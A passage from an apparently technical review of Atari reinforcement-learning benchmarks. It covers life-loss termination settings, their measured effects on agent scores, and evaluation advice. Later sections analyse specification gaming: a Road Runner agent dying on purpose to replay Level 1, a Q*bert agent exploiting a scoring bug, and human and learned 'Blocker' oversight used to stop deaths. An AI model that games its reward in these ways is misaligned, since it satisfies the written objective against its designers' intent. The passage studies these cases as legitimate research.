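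Flag-and-restart needs a separate evaluation because the agent never finishes a game in training. A recorder that waits for game over would log nothing if placed inside the wrapper, and only the first life of each game if placed outside it.

### Evaluating on full games

Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers* warns that a `reset()` which only plays a no-op can be confusing in evaluation, and recommends setting `terminal_on_life_loss` to False. Evaluation then uses full games, but the fire layer no longer serves the ball after every lost life, as it did in training. It serves only at the start of each game, so the agent has to press fire itself after the first death. An agent that never had to do this in training can get stuck at that point with four lives unused.

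The Farama Foundation lists six games that need an action to resume after each lost life: Bank Heist, Bowling, Breakout, Human Cannonball, Space War and Tennis. In these games, it is safer to evaluate with EpisodicLifeEnv still in place and the score recorder inside it. Each life then starts as it did in training, and the recorder still totals the score for the whole game. Alternatively, the researcher can add a wrapper that presses the required button after each death, and should report this with the score.

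One implementation on GitHub treats a lost life as terminal only in training mode, and handles a count of 0 lives the way Baselines does. The user has to switch out of training mode before each test, or the test will stop at the first death.

### A configuration checklist

For training:

- Write down whether a lost life gives no signal, a terminal flag or a penalty, and whether the game then continues or restarts. The option's name is not enough, because it means different things in different libraries.
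- Set the option explicitly instead of relying on the default, and record the library's version.
- Play one full game with a scripted agent. In a three-life game without bonus lives, game-over termination should give one flag and one restart, flag-and-continue three flags and one restart, and flag-and-restart three flags and three restarts.
- Put the score recorder inside both the life-loss wrapper and the reward-clipping wrapper. With flag-and-restart, plan separate test games from the beginning.
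- Check that a time limit starts a new game, and find out whether a wrapper or the agent presses fire after a death.

For evaluation:

- Count an episode as a whole game, from a real restart to game over or the time limit. If the code counts lives instead, a test over 30 episodes of Breakout covers only six games.
- Use the game's original points, even if the agent trained on clipped rewards.
- Look at what happens after the first death in at least one game, especially if the life-loss option was on in training and is off in the test.
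- Report the time limit, the sticky-action probability and the life-loss setting used in training next to the score.

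## Measured effects of ending training episodes at a lost life

Researchers have trained the same agent with and without a life-loss signal in at least five papers. In most of the games they tried, the signal raised the score or left it unchanged. In Montezuma's Revenge it seems to have cut the score by almost 90 per cent. The evidence is limited because most of the comparisons cover only a few games, and three of the five papers report theirs in an appendix.

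### DQN in Breakout and Seaquest

Roderick and colleagues trained DQN with life-loss termination and with game-over termination, for 50 million steps (200 million frames) each, and tested the network every 250,000 steps. In Breakout, scores rose much faster with life-loss termination. The agent with game-over termination reached similar scores about halfway through training, but its scores varied much more from test to test. In Seaquest, the agent with life-loss termination scored clearly better throughout training. Roderick and colleagues link this lasting gain to the game's complexity, since Seaquest has many more moving objects and longer episodes than Breakout.

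They call life-loss termination essential for reaching DQN's published scores. The Seaquest curve supports that better than the Breakout curve, where the agent trained with game-over termination caught up. They don't say how many runs are behind each curve, and DQN's scores can swing widely within a single run. The same paper describes a Breakout agent that averages over 400 points and then, after more training, only about 200. If each curve comes from one run, the extra variance under game-over termination could be chance. The Seaquest gap is harder to explain that way because it lasted throughout training.

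### DQN's successors

Castro and colleagues compared DQN with two later agents, C51 and Rainbow, averaging five runs per setting. Ending training episodes at a lost life improved scores in some of the simpler games. Whether episodes ended this way could change reported performance dramatically, but it affected DQN less than the later agents. Each graph shows DQN beside only one of the later agents, though Castro and colleagues report the same pattern for both.

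They don't explain why the later agents respond more strongly. One possible reason in Rainbow's case is that it learns from several steps at once. With three steps, the target is

y = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ max Q(s₃, a)

where s₃ is the state after the third step. If the agent dies on any of the three steps, the flag removes the last term. A single death therefore lowers the targets for the fatal step and for the two steps before it, even if the agent could still have escaped at that point. DQN's one-step target drops the term only on the fatal step. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because C51 also learns from one-step targets.

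Castro and colleagues also ran four agents under two sets of options, those from the original papers and the defaults of their own framework. In Seaquest, C51 beat the others by a large margin with the original options, while IQN led from early on with the defaults. In Space Invaders, the order of the agents stayed the same. The two sets differ in life-loss termination, sticky actions, the rate of random actions and several other options, so it is unclear how much of the change in Seaquest is due to the treatment of lives. Still, a ranking of algorithms under one paper's options may not hold under another's.

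### Life information in a stronger agent

The largest reported gains come from *Beyond The Rainbow*, whose agent, BTR, adds six improvements to Rainbow. Clark and colleagues tested life information, which stores a terminal flag at each lost life while the game continues. They used Atari-5, a set of five games whose results closely track those on the full collection. They mention three games in the text, but in the graph's caption they list Atari-5 and three random seeds (three runs with different random numbers).

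The graph has no printed values, but two other tables in the paper give BTR's scores after 200 million frames with and without life information:

| Game | Without life information | With life information | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle Zone | 168,340 | 445,827 | 2.65 |
| Double Dunk | 23 | 23 | 1.00 |
| Name This Game | 27,917 | 28,834 | 1.03 |
| Phoenix | 427,481 | 589,662 | 1.38 |
| Q\*bert | 42,927 | 130,348 | 3.04 |

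Double Dunk is a basketball game without lives, so the life-loss signal doesn't change the score. In the four games with lives, the smallest gain is 3 per cent, and the largest triples the score.

The paper converts each score to a scale on which random play is 0 and a human player is 1. It then summarises the five games with an interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarter of the results. On this measure BTR scores 7.74 without life information and 12.18 with it, a rise of 57 per cent. Both numbers equal the average of the middle three games, but those three include Name This Game only without life information and Q\*bert only with it. The scores per game are therefore a better guide to the effect than the summary.

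The two tables may also report different kinds of scores. The scores without life information are the best that BTR reached at any point in training. It is unclear from the table whether the scores with life information are also the best ones, although according to a footnote, all the paper's interquartile means use the best evaluation. The difference matters in Phoenix, where BTR's final networks averaged about 330,000 points, almost 100,000 below its best. If the scores with life information were final ones, the table would understate the gain.

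Clark and colleagues also tried layer normalization, which keeps a network's internal values in a steady range. It raised the interquartile mean from 7.74 to 8.19, a much smaller gain than life information gave. Researchers who introduced a new network and also switched the flag on could easily attribute the flag's gain to the network.

The same problem arises when researchers compare their agent with someone else's published scores. PQN, an agent from 2024 built for fast training, uses life information and has an interquartile mean of 3.86 on these games after 400 million frames. BTR's score is twice as high without life information and more than three times as high with it. In Q\*bert, BTR beats PQN by 35 per cent or by a factor of four, depending on whether BTR uses life information. Clark and colleagues ran BTR with life information to make this comparison fairer.

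### Montezuma's Revenge

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) found the opposite effect in a game where most agents score almost nothing. To leave the first room, the agent has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. Random button presses almost never lead to a reward. The researchers started from A3C, which trains one shared policy using many copies of the agent playing at the same time. A3C alone averaged less than one point.

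Their version, A3C+, also rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar screens. The extra reward is

0.01 / √(N + 0.01)

where N is an estimate of how often the agent has already seen a similar screen. A new screen is worth 0.1 and one seen a hundred times about 0.001. The program adds this to the game's own reward and then clips the sum to between −1 and 1.

The researchers give average scores for A3C+ after 200 million frames in four settings, with and without the life-loss signal and with and without sticky actions:

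| | With life-loss signal | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky actions, probability 0.25 | 142.50 | 1,127.05 |
| No sticky actions | 273.70 | 273.70 |

With sticky actions, the agent scored about eight times as much without the life-loss signal as with it. Its best score was 3,600, against 500 in the settings it outperformed. Bellemare and colleagues don't find this surprising, because losing a life in Montezuma's Revenge, as in most games, is very different from starting a new episode.

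The paper calls the result anecdotal, and problems in the reporting weaken it further. Two settings are listed with the same average, 273.70. Separate settings are unlikely to match to the second decimal place, so one of the figures is probably a copying error. If so, the bottom row of the table gives no evidence about the signal's effect. The text also attributes the maximum of 500 to the setting that reached 3,600, so it is unclear which settings stopped at 500.

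The third fault affects the paper's main score table, which covers 58 games. According to the text, the runs with sticky actions had no life-loss signal. Yet the table's sticky-action score for A3C+ in Montezuma's Revenge is 142.50, the score given elsewhere for runs with the signal. Either some or all of that column comes from runs with the signal, or the four settings are mislabeled. Mislabeling could reverse the finding, but this is unlikely because the text states that the signal hurt the agent.

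The fault matters for Road Runner, because the table looks like a comparison of the two settings and isn't one:

| Agent in Road Runner | Sticky actions, no signal according to the text | No sticky actions, with signal |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 36,934 | 41,059 |
| A3C+ | 49,030 | 50,646 |
| DQN | 31,614 | 24,933 |

If the labels are right, the two columns differ in both sticky actions and the life-loss signal, so the table can't separate their effects. If the first column also comes from runs with the signal, the columns differ only in sticky actions. The direction of the difference also varies by agent, with A3C and A3C+ scoring higher in the second column and DQN lower. The table therefore gives no evidence on whether ending episodes at a lost life raises or lowers scores in Road Runner.

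Castro and colleagues also write that life-loss termination hurts performance in some games, but they cite this paper for it, so the claim rests on one game and, in effect, one pair of numbers.

### Ensembles under both settings

*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* compares networks trained in an ensemble with a single network trained alone. Ten DQN-style networks trained together, with one network playing each episode and all ten learning from the shared data. Over 55 games, the individual networks in the ensemble scored worse than the network trained alone. The result was the same whether or not training episodes ended at a lost life.

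The main runs ended episodes only at game over. The researchers suspected this could matter, because in a long game one of the ten networks might control play for a long stretch while the other nine contribute nothing. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds, ending episodes at each lost life so that episodes were shorter and the active network changed more often. The ten networks individually still did worse than the single network.

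This fits the researchers' explanation that each network generates only about a tenth of the data it learns from, a share that shorter episodes don't change. Switching networks at every step didn't help either. The paper compares the algorithms within each setting but doesn't measure how much the setting changes their scores. Its results still show that some conclusions about algorithms hold under both termination rules, even though raw scores from the two settings aren't comparable.

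The experiment also points to a side effect on agents that make a choice at the start of each episode and keep it until the end, such as which network plays. In a game with five lives, a wrapper that ends the episode at every lost life makes these agents choose five times as often. Life information avoids this because it doesn't end the episode.

### Why the effect differs between games

A life-loss signal gives the learner an early warning of danger, but it also keeps it from seeing any reward that follows a death. Which effect matters more depends on the game, and the measurements so far are consistent with this.

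Ending episodes at a lost life helps because the agent's value estimates are never exact. Suppose that surviving is worth 5.00 to an agent and dying with lives left is worth 4.95, because most of what the agent loses lies far in the future. An error of 0.1 in either estimate can make dying look better. If the episode ends at a lost life, a death without points is worth 0, and the same error can't make dying look better. Roderick and colleagues similarly note that small errors in DQN can lead to very different policies when actions differ only in their distant rewards.

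Ending episodes at each lost life also makes the flag appear more often. In a five-life game under game-over termination, only one death in five carries it. The learner has to infer the harm of the other four from the later rewards it misses, which takes longer. Breakout suits the signal because a death there doesn't bring back any bricks, so the learner loses little by ignoring what comes next.

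A higher discount factor should make life information less necessary, because the learner then gives more weight to the lives it would lose. BTR uses 0.997 instead of 0.99, so a reward's weight halves every 231 steps instead of every 69. Life information still tripled its score in Q\*bert. BTR's games can last up to 27,000 steps, and even at 0.997 a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 5 per cent. Without life information, the learner therefore still gives almost no weight to most of the reward lost through a death in a long game.

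Montezuma's Revenge is different because points are rare and lie behind traps, so the caution that life-loss termination encourages hurts the agent. The bonus for unfamiliar screens also counts only up to the next death, so it may not make up for that caution. Castro and colleagues say that, in general, an agent trained this way can't learn the true consequences of losing a life.

Sticky actions could make this worse. An agent that can't time its jumps exactly will die more often on a good route, so the value it gives to dying has more influence on whether it takes that route. That would fit the large difference Bellemare and colleagues found with sticky actions. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the figures for the runs without sticky actions are too doubtful to help settle it.

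Life-loss termination should therefore help most in games where a player who stays alive scores steadily. It should hurt where progress requires risk, or where dying gives access to more points, as in the two-level example earlier. Results from several games support the first prediction, but only one game supports the second. None of the five papers tested enough games to predict the effect in a new one, so measuring it there requires training agents both with and without life-loss termination.

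### What published agents use

Recent agents are still divided between the two conventions. The table lists the training setting for each group of agents:

| Agents | Signal at a lost life in training | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, C51, Rainbow and IQN, as first published | Terminal flag | Castro and colleagues |
| The same four agents in Dopamine | None before game over | Castro and colleagues |
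| Fast and Efficient Rainbow (2021) | Terminal flag, game continues | *Beyond The Rainbow* |
| PQN (2024) | Terminal flag, game continues | *Beyond The Rainbow* |
| Double DQN and ensembles (2024) | None before game over | *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* |
| BTR (2025 conference version) | None before game over | *Beyond The Rainbow* |

Clark and colleagues reject comparisons between agents with and without life information, and they name Fast and Efficient Rainbow as one that receives it. But their main results table lists its scores next to BTR's. If those scores come from runs with life information, the comparison favors Fast and Efficient Rainbow, so BTR's lead is probably larger than the table shows.

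The same researchers used a life-loss signal outside benchmarking, when they trained their agent, BTR, to finish the last level of Super Mario Galaxy, a Nintendo Wii game. BTR received a reward of 1 for each life gained and −1 for each life lost, and the episode ended when it had no lives left or completed the level. The researchers' objection to life information concerns comparisons between agents, so it doesn't apply when the aim is to finish a level.

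None of the five comparisons covers Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an agent only 100,000 steps in each game. Roderick and colleagues tested their agents every 250,000 steps, so a run of that length would end before the first regular test. In their Breakout result, the signal helped most early on, which suggests that it could matter a great deal in such short runs. The result doesn't show how much, and a different agent could behave differently. Readers of an Atari 100k score can check the life-loss setting in that paper's list of options.

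### Scores without a count of deliberate deaths

None of the five comparisons counted deliberate deaths under either setting. They report scores, which don't show how the agent got its points. If an agent scores more under game-over termination, it may have learned to take useful risks, as Bellemare and colleagues' agent may have, or to die for extra points. If it scores more with the flag, it may be better at staying alive, but it could still be using a score exploit that doesn't involve dying.

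Bellemare and colleagues sorted the Atari games by how hard they are to explore, and listed eight, including Road Runner and Seaquest, in which an agent that explores with occasional random actions ends up with a score exploit. The higher Seaquest score that Roderick and colleagues measured with life-loss termination is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the agent played the game as its designers intended. To find out whether life-loss termination prevents deliberate deaths, researchers would have to train the same agent with and without it and record where and when the agent dies, as well as its score.

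## Road Runner: dying to replay an easy level

The main published account of deliberate deaths in Road Runner is a 2017 paper by Saunders and colleagues. They wanted to know whether a person could watch a learning agent closely enough to keep it from ever making a certain kind of mistake. For this game, the mistake they chose was losing a life in Level 1. Unsupervised agents kept dying there, partly because a well-timed death raised their scores.

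### The game

Atari released Road Runner for the 2600 in 1989. The player runs left along a desert road while Wile E. Coyote gives chase. According to Gym Library's *Road Runner*, score points are the only reward an agent gets, so a death costs it nothing directly. Arcade History's *Road Runner [Model CX2663]*, a catalogue entry for the cartridge, gives the full scoring rules:

| Event | Points |
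|---|---|
| Eating a pile of birdseed | 100 for the first pile, then 100 more for each further pile in a row, up to 1,000 |
| Eating steel shot | 100 |
| Luring the Coyote into a mine, cannonball or rock | 200 |
| Luring the Coyote into a truck | 1,000 |

Missing a pile sets the value of the next one back to 100, so an unbroken run of birdseed is worth more than the same number of scattered piles. Eating ten piles in a row scores 5,500 points, compared with 1,500 if the player misses a pile after every second one. Long runs are easiest to maintain where nothing forces the player off course.

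Level 1 is easy. An expert player who describes each level on TASVideos, a site for runs that players assemble frame by frame with software tools, calls it a tutorial. The Coyote never catches a player who keeps running left, and the only other danger is an occasional truck. Level 2 adds pits and landmines that the player has to jump over. The expert still finds it simple, but an agent that has learned little more than to run left and eat birdseed may fall into the first pit. From Level 3 on, the Coyote can put on roller skates and catch up.

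The game has eight levels and then repeats them, with a copy of Level 5 in place of Level 1. Once an agent leaves Level 1, it can't get back to the birdseed there until a new game starts.

Players begin with three lives. They lose one when the Coyote catches them, carries them off in a rocket or shoots them with a cannon, or when they hit a truck or a mine, fall off a cliff or are hit by a falling rock. Arcade History's rules mention no way to earn another life. With three lives, at most two deaths in a game can lead to a replay, because the third ends the game. If the game did award lives for points, an agent could earn back the life it lost to replay Level 1, and could repeat the level until a time limit stopped it. Checking whether the ALE's count of remaining lives ever rises during a game would show whether players can earn lives.

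Lobsterzelda (2019) explains in *Submission #6392*, an earlier account by the same expert, that the Coyote slides forward for a few frames after catching the Road Runner and then carries him off the screen. The player loses the life only after this, and an obstacle can still hit the Coyote during the slide and free the player. A life-loss signal in this game therefore arrives some time after the mistake that caused the death, and the learner has to trace it back to that mistake.

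### What the agent learned

Saunders and colleagues report that an agent that dies at a precise time must repeat part of Level 1, where it earns more points than it would in Level 2. They call this a local optimum in which a human player would never get stuck. The agent gains by dying as long as the replayed part is worth more than a life in Level 2, which is the condition from the two-level example.

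An agent with three lives that goes straight on to Level 2 earns the points from three lives there, while one that dies twice first earns the points from two replays and one life in Level 2. Saunders and colleagues don't report how many points a replay or a life in Level 2 is worth, but the scoring rules suggest how large the gap can be. If the replayed part has ten piles of birdseed and the agent eats all of them, the replay is worth at least 5,500 points. An agent that falls into a pit after three piles in Level 2 gets 600 points for that life, assuming the value of a pile starts again at 100.

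The agent has trouble abandoning this strategy because most training methods adjust a policy in small steps and keep the steps that raise the return. An agent that dies once in Level 1 instead of twice gives up a replay for one more poor attempt at Level 2, so its score falls. It would need many such attempts to learn Level 2, but its deaths in Level 1 use up the lives it needs for them. A human player learns to jump over a pit in a few tries and soon has no reason to replay Level 1.

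The best policy almost certainly does not die to replay Level 1. The judge of Lobsterzelda's run notes that someone played through 100 levels and found no new hazards after the eighth. A player that good collects birdseed in every level, so two partial replays of Level 1 add little. The answer is less clear under a short time limit, because a perfect player would then maximize points per second, and Level 1 might have the highest rate in the game. Nobody seems to have measured this.

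The agent trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which further narrows the comparison to rewards in the near future. Lobsterzelda's run, which aimed for speed, took 24,231 frames for eight levels, or about 3,000 per level. If the agent chose an action every four frames, a level lasts about 750 decisions, and a reward that far away has a weight of about 0.0005. So 1,000 points at the start of Level 2 are worth about half a point to the agent at the start of Level 1. Level 2 can affect the agent's choice only near the end of Level 1, when Level 2's first pits and mines are seconds away.

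This may also explain why the agent has to time its death precisely. In the middle of Level 1, the road ahead is as safe as the road behind, so going back gains nothing unless the earlier stretch has more birdseed. Near the end, dying lets the agent replay a stretch it can play well instead of moving on to one it can't. Saunders and colleagues don't say where on the road the agent died or how far back the game sent it, so this explanation is a guess.

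### Which signal the agent trained with

The agent could learn this behavior only if its learner counted the points that came after a death. Saunders and colleagues used Double DQN, a variant of DQN, for Space Invaders and A3C for Pong and Road Runner. According to their appendix, Double DQN's episodes ended with each life but the game restarted only at game over, which is flag-and-continue. The appendix lists no such setting for A3C, so the Road Runner agent probably trained with game-over termination.

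This is more plausible because Saunders and colleagues built their Double DQN agent on OpenAI Baselines, which turns the life-loss flag on by default, and their A3C agent on a different OpenAI program, the Universe Starter Agent. The extra line may simply have come with Baselines.

The behavior also fits game-over termination. Under life-loss termination, an agent might still die often through clumsiness, but it would have no reason to time its deaths for a replay. This argument becomes circular, though, if the deliberate deaths are then presented as evidence that game-over termination permits them. The missing line in the appendix is independent evidence, but researchers sometimes leave settings out of such lists. Saunders and colleagues released their code on GitHub, so a reader could settle the question by checking the part that sets up the game for the A3C agent for a wrapper like EpisodicLifeEnv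 or any line that compares the number of lives before and after a step.

Another setting may matter to anyone trying to reproduce the exploit. The A3C agent's rewards were not clipped. Saunders and colleagues divided the points by 100, so the first pile in a run was worth 1 and the tenth 10. The learner could therefore see how much a long run of birdseed was worth. With clipping, every pile is worth 1:

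| Ten piles of birdseed | Points | Reward divided by 100 | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in a row | 5,500 | 55 | 10 |
| A missed pile after every second one | 1,500 | 15 | 10 |

An agent with clipped rewards would have less reason to prefer Level 1, though it would still have some, because it survives longer there and so eats more piles. Clipping and the life-loss flag in a DQN-style run both weaken the incentive compared with the 2017 set-up, so if the agent doesn't die deliberately in such a run, that doesn't cast doubt on the original report.

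### How the story spread

Saunders and colleagues treat the exploit as already known and cite the 2016 paper on count-based exploration by Bellemare and colleagues. That paper's appendix lists Road Runner among eight games with a score exploit, where an agent maximizes the score without achieving the game's stated objective. The others are Beam Rider, Kangaroo, Krull, Kung-Fu Master, Seaquest, Tutankham and Up n Down. Bellemare and colleagues say such behavior is optimal by the ALE's measure but uninteresting to humans.

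The appendix doesn't describe the exploit in any of the eight games. It discusses lost lives only as a training signal and doesn't connect them with the exploits. Bellemare and colleagues call their sorting of the games rough and don't use the score-exploit group in their experiments. The citation therefore supports the claim that researchers had seen agents score highly in Road Runner without playing it properly. The explanation that agents do so by dying comes from Saunders and colleagues, who watched videos of their agents and published some of the videos.

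The case later appeared in lists of specification gaming, which is behavior that satisfies the objective a designer wrote down but not the one they intended. Entries in these lists are usually a line or two long, and the Road Runner entry is that the agent kills itself in Level 1 to avoid losing in Level 2. This description differs from the original account in a way that matters for preventing the behavior.

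The agent loses one life and no points whether it dies in Level 1 or Level 2. Delaying Level 2 would not by itself make dying worthwhile, because the agent would still have to face Level 2 or lose all its lives first. Dying is worthwhile because the agent can eat the Level 1 birdseed again for more points. The short version is right that the agent does badly in Level 2, since a good player would have no use for the replay, but it leaves out this reward.

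The two accounts also predict different behavior if birdseed already eaten in Level 1 gave no points the second time. An agent avoiding Level 2 would keep dying, while an agent dying to replay Level 1 would stop. Nobody has published this experiment, though it would need only a small wrapper that tracks the furthest point reached and withholds rewards before it. Until someone runs it, the evidence is the game's scoring and what Saunders and colleagues saw in their videos, both of which favor the replay explanation.

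### Blocking the deaths

To prevent deaths in Level 1, Saunders and colleagues had a person watch a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and block any action that was about to cost the agent a life. They then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it took over for the rest of training, another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Whenever it blocked an action in Road Runner, the agent received a penalty and had to choose again. The Blocker never blocked the action it rated least dangerous, so the agent could always move.

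| Condition | Deaths in Level 1 per frame | One death every |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0.005 | 200 frames |
| First version of the Blocker | 0.002 | 500 frames |
| Blocker after correction | 0.0001 | 10,000 frames |

Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes looking for wrong labels among the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then corrected the labels and retrained it. The retrained Blocker reduced the death rate to one-fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but it did not prevent every death.

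The rate of 0.005 is not a rate of deliberate deaths. It equals one Level 1 death every 200 frames, so if a game has only three lives, the average game lasted at most 600 frames. Even if each frame stands for a decision that covers four console frames, that is only 2,400 console frames, and Lobsterzelda needed about 3,000 for an average level. On these figures, the typical game without oversight ended before a fast expert would have reached Level 2.

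One explanation is that many of these deaths were failures, especially early in training. Saunders and colleagues write in a footnote that the game gives agents an incentive to avoid dying in Level 1, but that their agents never became good enough to learn this. The other explanation is that the game awards lives that the published rules don't mention. An agent could then die in Level 1 far more than three times in a game, and the exploit would produce a high death rate. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would need to compare the death rate with the reward over time.

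### Penalizing the deaths

Saunders and colleagues also tried replacing blocking with a penalty. A person first blocked the agent's dangerous actions, as before. After that, the agent could die but received a large negative reward for doing so. The penalty was 15,000 larger than the agents' best score, so dying deliberately could no longer increase the agent's total reward.

The penalized agent died much less often than the agent without oversight. But its death rate did not appear to be falling to zero, and at random times it got stuck with a policy that made it die quickly and repeatedly. These deaths look like breakdowns in learning. If the penalty reached the learner each time, they can't have been deliberate in the sense used here, since each one lowered the return.

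For Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced similar failures to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learning as it trains on new data. An agent that has stopped making a mistake no longer sees examples of it, so later updates can erase what it knew about the consequences. It then has to repeat the mistake to relearn them. The forbidden act was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, which the agent attempted about 0.012 times per episode while it was still learning. The rate fell to 0.003 with learning switched off, and to zero when the agent also always took its most probable action. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave a forbidden action kept swinging between one in a billion and 0.3.

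Saunders and colleagues report this test only for Pong, so forgetting is a likely but unestablished explanation in Road Runner. The size of the penalty could also be to blame. They acknowledge that deep reinforcement learning doesn't always cope well with rewards far outside the usual range, and a single penalty here outweighed everything the agent could earn in a game. A third possibility is that the software failed to penalize some deaths. The human's blocking decisions defined which actions were forbidden. If a network trained on those decisions applied the penalty, the agent would have received no penalty for any death the network failed to recognize, and it could still have gained by dying that way.

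Across the three games, the agents with a Blocker improved faster and scored much higher than the penalized ones. Saunders and colleagues don't make the same comparison with the agent that was free to die, so their results don't show how many points the exploit was worth.

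## Other cases in which dying pays

The Road Runner agent died to collect the same points again. Agents can also gain from dying in other ways, but the evidence for these varies. In the table, "observed" means that researchers saw a trained agent do this, "argued" means that they explained how an agent would gain, and "possible" means that the gain follows from the set-up but nobody seems to have reported it.

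| What the agent gains | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Points, apparently without losing a life | Q\*bert | Observed |
| A new game, with its early rewards available again | Any game, if training uses no terminal flag | Argued |
| An end to negative rewards | Simple grid worlds | Observed |
| An end to negative rewards | Atari games | Argued |
| Unfamiliar screens | Atari games, for agents that train on curiosity | Possible, but these agents mostly avoid death |
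| A quick way back to a locked door | Montezuma's Revenge | Argued, with indirect evidence |
| A way past hazards | Pitfall | Argued |

### Points and a refunded life in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, which change color when landed on. A round ends when every cube has the right color. The most dangerous enemy is a snake called Coily. According to the instruction manual, Parker Brothers' *Q\*bert* (1983), the only way to get rid of Coily is to wait until he is close and hop onto a flying disc beside the pyramid. The disc carries Q\*bert to safety while Coily falls.

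In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) describe an agent that gathered some points at the start of the game and then stopped trying to complete the pyramid. It repeatedly let Coily come right next to it and jumped off the edge, and Coily jumped after it. According to the researchers, the agent lost a life each time, but the points for killing Coily were enough to earn the life back.

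The researchers had trained the agent with an evolution strategy, which doesn't estimate returns. In each round, the program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, let each copy play one game, and combined the 50 best into the next network. An episode covered all the agent's lives, up to a limit of 25,000 steps, so that the agent could learn strategies spanning several lives. The researchers neither discounted nor clipped the points. A death therefore counted against a copy only if it lowered the score of the whole game.

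The manual gives 500 points for luring Coily off the pyramid, 25 for changing a cube to its final color and 3,100 for completing a round. The player starts with four Q\*berts, and after a fall the next one appears on the top cube. Extra Q\*berts come only from completed rounds, one after the first five and then one after every four. These rules don't fit the researchers' explanation:

| Account of the cycle | Points per cycle | Lives per cycle | Longest possible run |
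|---|---|---|---|
| The manual's rules, with each fall costing a life | +500 | −1 | 4 falls, 2,000 points |
| Points buy the life back | +500 | −1, then +1 | Until the time limit |
| The fall costs no life | +500 | 0 | Until the time limit |

Under the manual's rules, the agent would run out of lives after four falls and score less than the bonus for one completed round. If the points for one Coily were enough to earn a life, the game would have to award a life about every 500 points, and the bonus for one completed round would then earn six extra lives.

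Players of the game give a simpler explanation. According to Atari Compendium, a website that lists bugs in Atari games, a player who jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right with Coily close behind doesn't lose a life. Each jump earns 500 points, so about 200 jumps on the first pyramid take the score past 100,000, where the counter starts again. The site lists the researchers' discovery as a similar bug, in which the player jumps off to the left from the left-hand cube just below the top. In the forum thread *qbert infinite points* (mckafka99, 2018), a player called FujiSkunk describes a jump from the top cube in the same way, saying that Coily follows, the death doesn't count, and the trick works every time.

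The players' account fits the manual better, so the agent probably never lost the life it seemed to earn back. If so, this is a score exploit that looks like a deliberate death. Printing the ALE's count of lives during one cycle would settle the question. If the count never falls, a wrapper such as EpisodicLifeEnv would not flag a life loss, and the agent could go on jumping. If the count falls and then recovers, ending the episode at each life loss would leave later cycles' points out of the agent's return, though the agent would still receive the 500 points for the current one.

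Reward clipping would weaken the incentive more reliably. After clipping, luring Coily off the pyramid gives the same reward as coloring one cube. Chrabaszcz and colleagues link their agents' pursuit of high-value events to the unclipped rewards. In Space Invaders, for example, their best agent hit the mothership every time it appeared.

It is unclear how often the jumping strategy arose, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe only one agent that used it and don't say which training run produced it. Their three longest runs in Q\*bert, at the setting they used for all games, averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points over 30 test games each. The highest average comes from a different bug, in which the agent completes the first round and then keeps hopping around while the platforms blink and the score climbs to almost a million. The agent triggered this bug in only 8 of the 30 games and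 scored low in the other 22.

The other two averages are also low for an agent that can keep gaining 500 points indefinitely. At 15 decisions a second, 25,000 steps last about 28 minutes, so even one jump every ten seconds would earn about 83,000 points. Either the cycle usually broke down early, or the agent came from one of the runs the researchers trained with other settings.

The same paper describes deaths that look deliberate but aren't. In Seaquest, most of the agents dived to the bottom of the sea and fired left and right until they ran out of oxygen. In Alien, the best agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to the place where enemies appear, but it couldn't tell when the effect had worn off. These agents died because they had not learned to detect the danger, and they gained nothing by dying.

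### A fresh start

An agent can also gain from ending the whole game if the learner treats the next game as a continuation of the last one. In their paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues describe how an agent could find a reward near the start, get a game over on purpose, and repeat this endlessly. They give this as a reason to keep the terminal flag for game points. They kept it in their experiments, which therefore don't show whether an agent would learn the cycle.

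Dying on purpose earns more reward in this invented example. An agent can reach a reward 100 steps into the game, and it needs another 100 steps to lose all its lives. If it dies and restarts each time, it gets a reward every 200 steps. If it plays on, it finds another reward of the same size every 250 steps. In 1,000 steps, restarting gives five rewards and playing on gives four. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return from the start of the game is about 0.42 for restarting and 0.40 for playing on.

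The restarting agent would score badly in a test, however, because a score covers one game and this agent gets only one reward per game. Deliberate deaths in Road Runner, by contrast, can raise the score. A terminal flag at game over is enough to remove the incentive to restart.

Burda and colleagues removed the flag for one part of the reward, a bonus for unfamiliar screens. A fixed network with random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The bonus is the prediction error, which shrinks as the agent sees similar screens more often. Burda and colleagues argue that the agent should count all the new things it could still find, whether in this game or a later one.

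They therefore split the return into two parts,

R = R_E + R_I

where R_E is the return from game points and R_I the return from the bonus. The network estimates each part separately, as V_E and V_I, and adds the two estimates to judge how good a state is. At a game over, the simplest form of the two targets is

y_E = e

y_I = i + γ_I V_I(s′)

where e is the last step's game reward, i its bonus, γ_I the discount factor for bonuses and s′ the first state of the new game. The estimate for points stops at the game over, and the estimate for bonuses continues into the next game. The agent can't exploit this by restarting again and again, because the opening screens soon become familiar and give almost no bonus. A reward of points near the start gives the same amount every time.

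The split also allows different discount factors for points and bonuses. In Montezuma's Revenge, raising the factor for points from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the agent's performance, but raising the factor for bonuses as well made it worse.

In the same game, Burda and colleagues tested continuing the bonus past a game over. This helped agents trained on the bonus alone find more rooms and score more points. With a discount factor of 0.999, one run found 21 rooms, and in four of the five runs the best return was 6,700 points. When agents also trained on points, continuing the bonus led to a smaller increase in rooms found and left their average score about the same.

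### An end to losses

Burda and colleagues argue in their study of curiosity that negative rewards make an agent end its episodes quickly, but they don't report an agent that did so. The clearest documented case of this behavior comes from another kind of environment.

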